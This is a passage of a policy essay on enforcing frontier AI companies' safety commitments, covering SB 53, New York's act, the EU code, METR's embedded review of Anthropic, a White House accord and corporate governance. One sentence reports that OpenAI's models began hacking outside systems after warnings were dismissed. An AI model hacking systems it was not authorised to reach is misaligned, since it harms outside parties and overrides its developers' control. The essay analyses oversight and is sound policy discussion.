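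SB 53 does little to discourage a company from rewriting its promises. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after the act took effect, and nothing in the act prevented it. The act also lets a company change its framework and tell the public up to 30 days later.

Companies have also kept their better-known promises partly separate from these laws. GovAI notes that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and OpenAI has a companion framework for the same purpose. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, California would have a weaker case than the words "comply with" suggest. The separation was predictable, because once a promise has legal force, lawyers will want it to be modest, and the company will put its more ambitious goals elsewhere.

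An early test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and its Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against a misaligned model at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work on their own over long periods. It did not think this one could. Only California's attorney general can sue under the act, and there is no sign that he has fined anyone over the release. The act gave critics an official to complain to, but the framework's vague wording protected OpenAI from legal action, much as vague wording protects companies from bad publicity.

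The version of the act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than the final one. It forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. This ban would have been a red line set by the state, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal before the act was final.

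The European code goes further than either state because it requires frameworks to cover specific dangers, including harmful manipulation. This is presumably why OpenAI covers manipulation in its companion framework after dropping persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. The fines are also much larger, up to $1.2 billion for a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion. But the Commission gained its power to fine only in August 2026, and nobody knows how willing it will be to fine American companies. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

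The federal government has tried to override the state laws, so far without success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House then proposed a national framework to replace them. In July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* still listed the framework as not enacted. At the end of November, Dario Amodei was still arguing about how a future federal bill should treat state law.

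### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

A regulator mostly sees what a company files. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access like that of employees. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea whether or not other companies followed. Reuters reported on 15 October that Anthropic had given METR such access.

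Until then, METR had worked under more restrictive terms. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could edit METR's summary of a test of Claude Mythos 5.1. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, wrote that Anthropic could have vetoed their review.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR had to go on | What Anthropic could do to the text |
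|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days' access to the model | Review and edit it |
| Review of the August Risk Report on misaligned AI (October) | The internal version of the report | Veto or redact it, though it did neither |
| Review of the August Risk Report on automated research, and an assessment of its speed (November) | The private report, internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact it, but METR could disclose this and say whether its findings depended on the missing material |

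The November review shows what this access can achieve. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

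Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it was not exactly false. But Anthropic's threshold for automated research also uses a factor of two. Someone who read only the public report would have thought the company was safely below that threshold, when its own experts were unsure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone who had seen the private version of Anthropic's report could have discovered how it differed from the public one.

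In May, METR had caught a smaller problem in Anthropic's February report, which had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that had appeared after the report, including METR's own tests.

METR could not make Anthropic act on either finding. Anthropic declared its threshold met five days after the November review, but its upcoming share sale may have influenced that decision as much as the review did. The inspection was also small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could refuse particular requests, and METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models.

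Readers also have to take much of the result on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table showing which important evidence METR could discuss despite Anthropic's redactions and which it could not. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would bring METR's evidence to people with the power to act on it.

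In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks the comparison with banks fails. Bank supervisors have influence because the government put them there and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who wrote that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Karpf also expects evaluators to apply for much better-paid jobs at the company they are inspecting. He thinks the arrangement resembles Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more than it resembles banking supervision.

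The comparison with Enron is unfair about money, since Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in a single year, while METR takes no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. METR's two critical reviews are also some evidence that Anthropic has not captured it. But Karpf is right about access, because an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid a finding that would end the relationship. METR has not yet published a finding that badly damaged Anthropic. The arrangement would look much stronger if METR published one and kept its access.

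### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

The accord describes four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor also checks it. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

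The accord imposes no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. According to its text, lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

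The accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop and no penalty for ignoring an auditor. The auditor reports to the company's own board, so the public might never learn about a failure. Still, a company that follows the accord would at least have someone checking from the inside, whereas the 2023 White House commitments left researchers to look for evidence on company websites. The accord is too recent to tell whether the six signatories have kept to it.

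A voluntary promise can also become legally enforceable later, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook accepted an order not to do so again. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion after the commission found that it had violated the order. The process took eight years and depended on the commission being willing to bring the case. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair, who argues that the commission could be much more aggressive towards AI companies now.

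### Directors, trustees and shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is the company through which OpenAI does business. Under Delaware law, directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public benefit and the interests of people it affects. The law mostly protects directors who choose to lose money for safety. It does much less to compel them to, because courts accept any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve, and the public cannot sue to enforce this duty.

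Shareholders can sue, and Anthropic's November share sale let many more of them do so. In a private company, the shareholders suing must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,100 shares at Anthropic's offer price of $83. A charity or a worried former employee could own that many, but most investors will not want to sue over decisions that increased profits.

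On paper, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger check. Its trustees own no shares in the company, and Anthropic designed it to elect a majority of the board. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. No case of the Trust overruling management on safety is publicly known, though it may never have needed to, or it may have got its way in private.

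The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them, although it held only about 26 per cent of the company's shares when this structure took effect in October 2025. OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general that, on questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. However, the foundation's board and the company's board initially had almost the same members, so the foundation was largely supervising itself.

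In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its greatest power and dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Another board might do better, because this dispute was not about a published red line and the directors explained themselves badly. But the employees also had money at stake, since many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Directors who want to enforce a limit that would reduce the company's value need support from employees who would lose money as a result.

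Anthropic's share sale has greatly raised the legal cost of a false statement. People who buy newly issued shares can sue over a material falsehood or omission in the offering documents without proving intent to deceive. If those documents turned out to have misdescribed a danger threshold, and the shares fell from $83 to $70, claims on the 1.127 billion shares sold could reach about $14.7 billion, though Anthropic could reduce that by showing that other news caused part of the fall. California could fine it $1 million for the same statement. The statutory protection for forecasts also doesn't cover a company's first share sale, so Anthropic had good reason to choose its words carefully when it told investors that it expected to meet its threshold.

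Securities law protects investors, however, and a company can comply with it by disclosing a danger and carrying on. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who received that warning will struggle to claim that they weren't told of the risks. To sue over statements Anthropic makes after the sale, they will usually also have to show that it lied or was reckless.

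Shareholders have occasionally sued directors for neglecting safety and recovered money. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders accused the directors of failing to oversee aircraft safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle in 2021. The judge had pointed out that no board committee was responsible for safety, a gap that the accord's fourth layer would fill. The money went to Boeing, not to the victims' families.

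The sale also increases the pressure to grow. According to the same Reuters report, Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and people who bought at $83 presumably expect some of that growth. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder. OpenAI still had private shareholders, however, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Karpf observes that Amodei's concerns were not strong enough to make him wait.

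### Staff who leave and staff who stay

Employees see things that no director or evaluator will, but executives can ignore their warnings. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report those risks to the authorities. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who complained. Anthropic's policy also includes an anonymous channel for reporting violations. Such a channel would not have helped at OpenAI if the executives had heard the warnings and disagreed with them.

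Staff can resign and say why. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left too. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

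Robinson's departure is worrying because outsiders rely on the reports he oversaw. But a claim that a company's culture is "broken" is hard to prove or disprove. Caitlin Kalinowski's objection to OpenAI's Pentagon deal was easier to assess because she named the limits the company had failed to settle. A former employee who identified a false sentence in a safety report would be even more useful, because California's attorney general could act on it.

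On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave. There is a good argument for this, because frontier developers compete fiercely for a small number of skilled people, and losing them slows the work. A respected safety team also makes a company look more responsible than it may be. People who stay get used to the company, and their savings depend more and more on its share price.

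The argument for staying is that someone less worried would otherwise take the job. Some safety research also requires access to the most advanced models, and a person who leaves can no longer see whether the company is keeping its promises. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic even though he personally estimates the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He considers current models low-risk, and if he is right, people like him may have time to improve the next ones.

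How much influence employees and recruits have depends largely on how companies respond to losing them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this a few times. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may exaggerate such reasons to seem a good fit. But if Amodei is right that recruits' choices influence companies, departures should too, provided that the people who leave say what would have kept them.

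The choice between working inside a developer and working outside it is also less stark than it seems. Someone who moved from a developer to an evaluator with employee-like access would still see much of what insiders see, and would be free to publish at least some of it. METR had the equivalent of two and a half people examining Anthropic, and regulators need the same scarce skills.

### Should Anthropic help to write the law?

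Anthropic has asked for laws stronger than those it already faces. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require safety frameworks and reports on individual models. In June 2026 the company proposed a federal law that would add compulsory outside evaluation and regular reports on a developer's overall risk. The Decoder reports that the plan also included civil penalties for false statements, whistleblower protections and a federal power to block dangerous models. In November, Amodei added proposals for embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a mechanism for slowing frontier AI development as a whole.

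Karpf objects that companies should not design their own limits. He accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but says the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which would be asking the government to impose Anthropic's practices on its competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June plan would draw accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. The worry has a sound economic basis, because evaluators and security teams take up a much smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a start-up's.

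Parts of the proposal are hard to explain as an attempt to get comfortable rules. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic's own trial period is 14 days. If the company finished a new model every 120 days (an invented figure), 14 days would be about an eighth of the cycle and 90 days three-quarters of it, so the law would slow Anthropic far more than its current practice does. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also takes two positions that a company seeking only comfortable rules would have opposed. He says that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect an AI company from negligence suits.

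Anthropic's interests are more likely to show in details such as who chooses the evaluator. The June plan would require a developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, but the evaluator's fee would be a financial tie. Anthropic's proposed solution is a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't pick a lenient one.

There is good evidence that it matters how auditors are assigned. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80 per cent less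 likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic has only some of the features that worked in Gujarat. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, but it chose METR, and the redactions prevent outsiders from rechecking most of the evidence METR relied on. A legislature could fix both problems by giving a public body the power to assign evaluators and send a second team to check the same data. Congress can ask Anthropic for technical advice without letting the company choose the evaluators.
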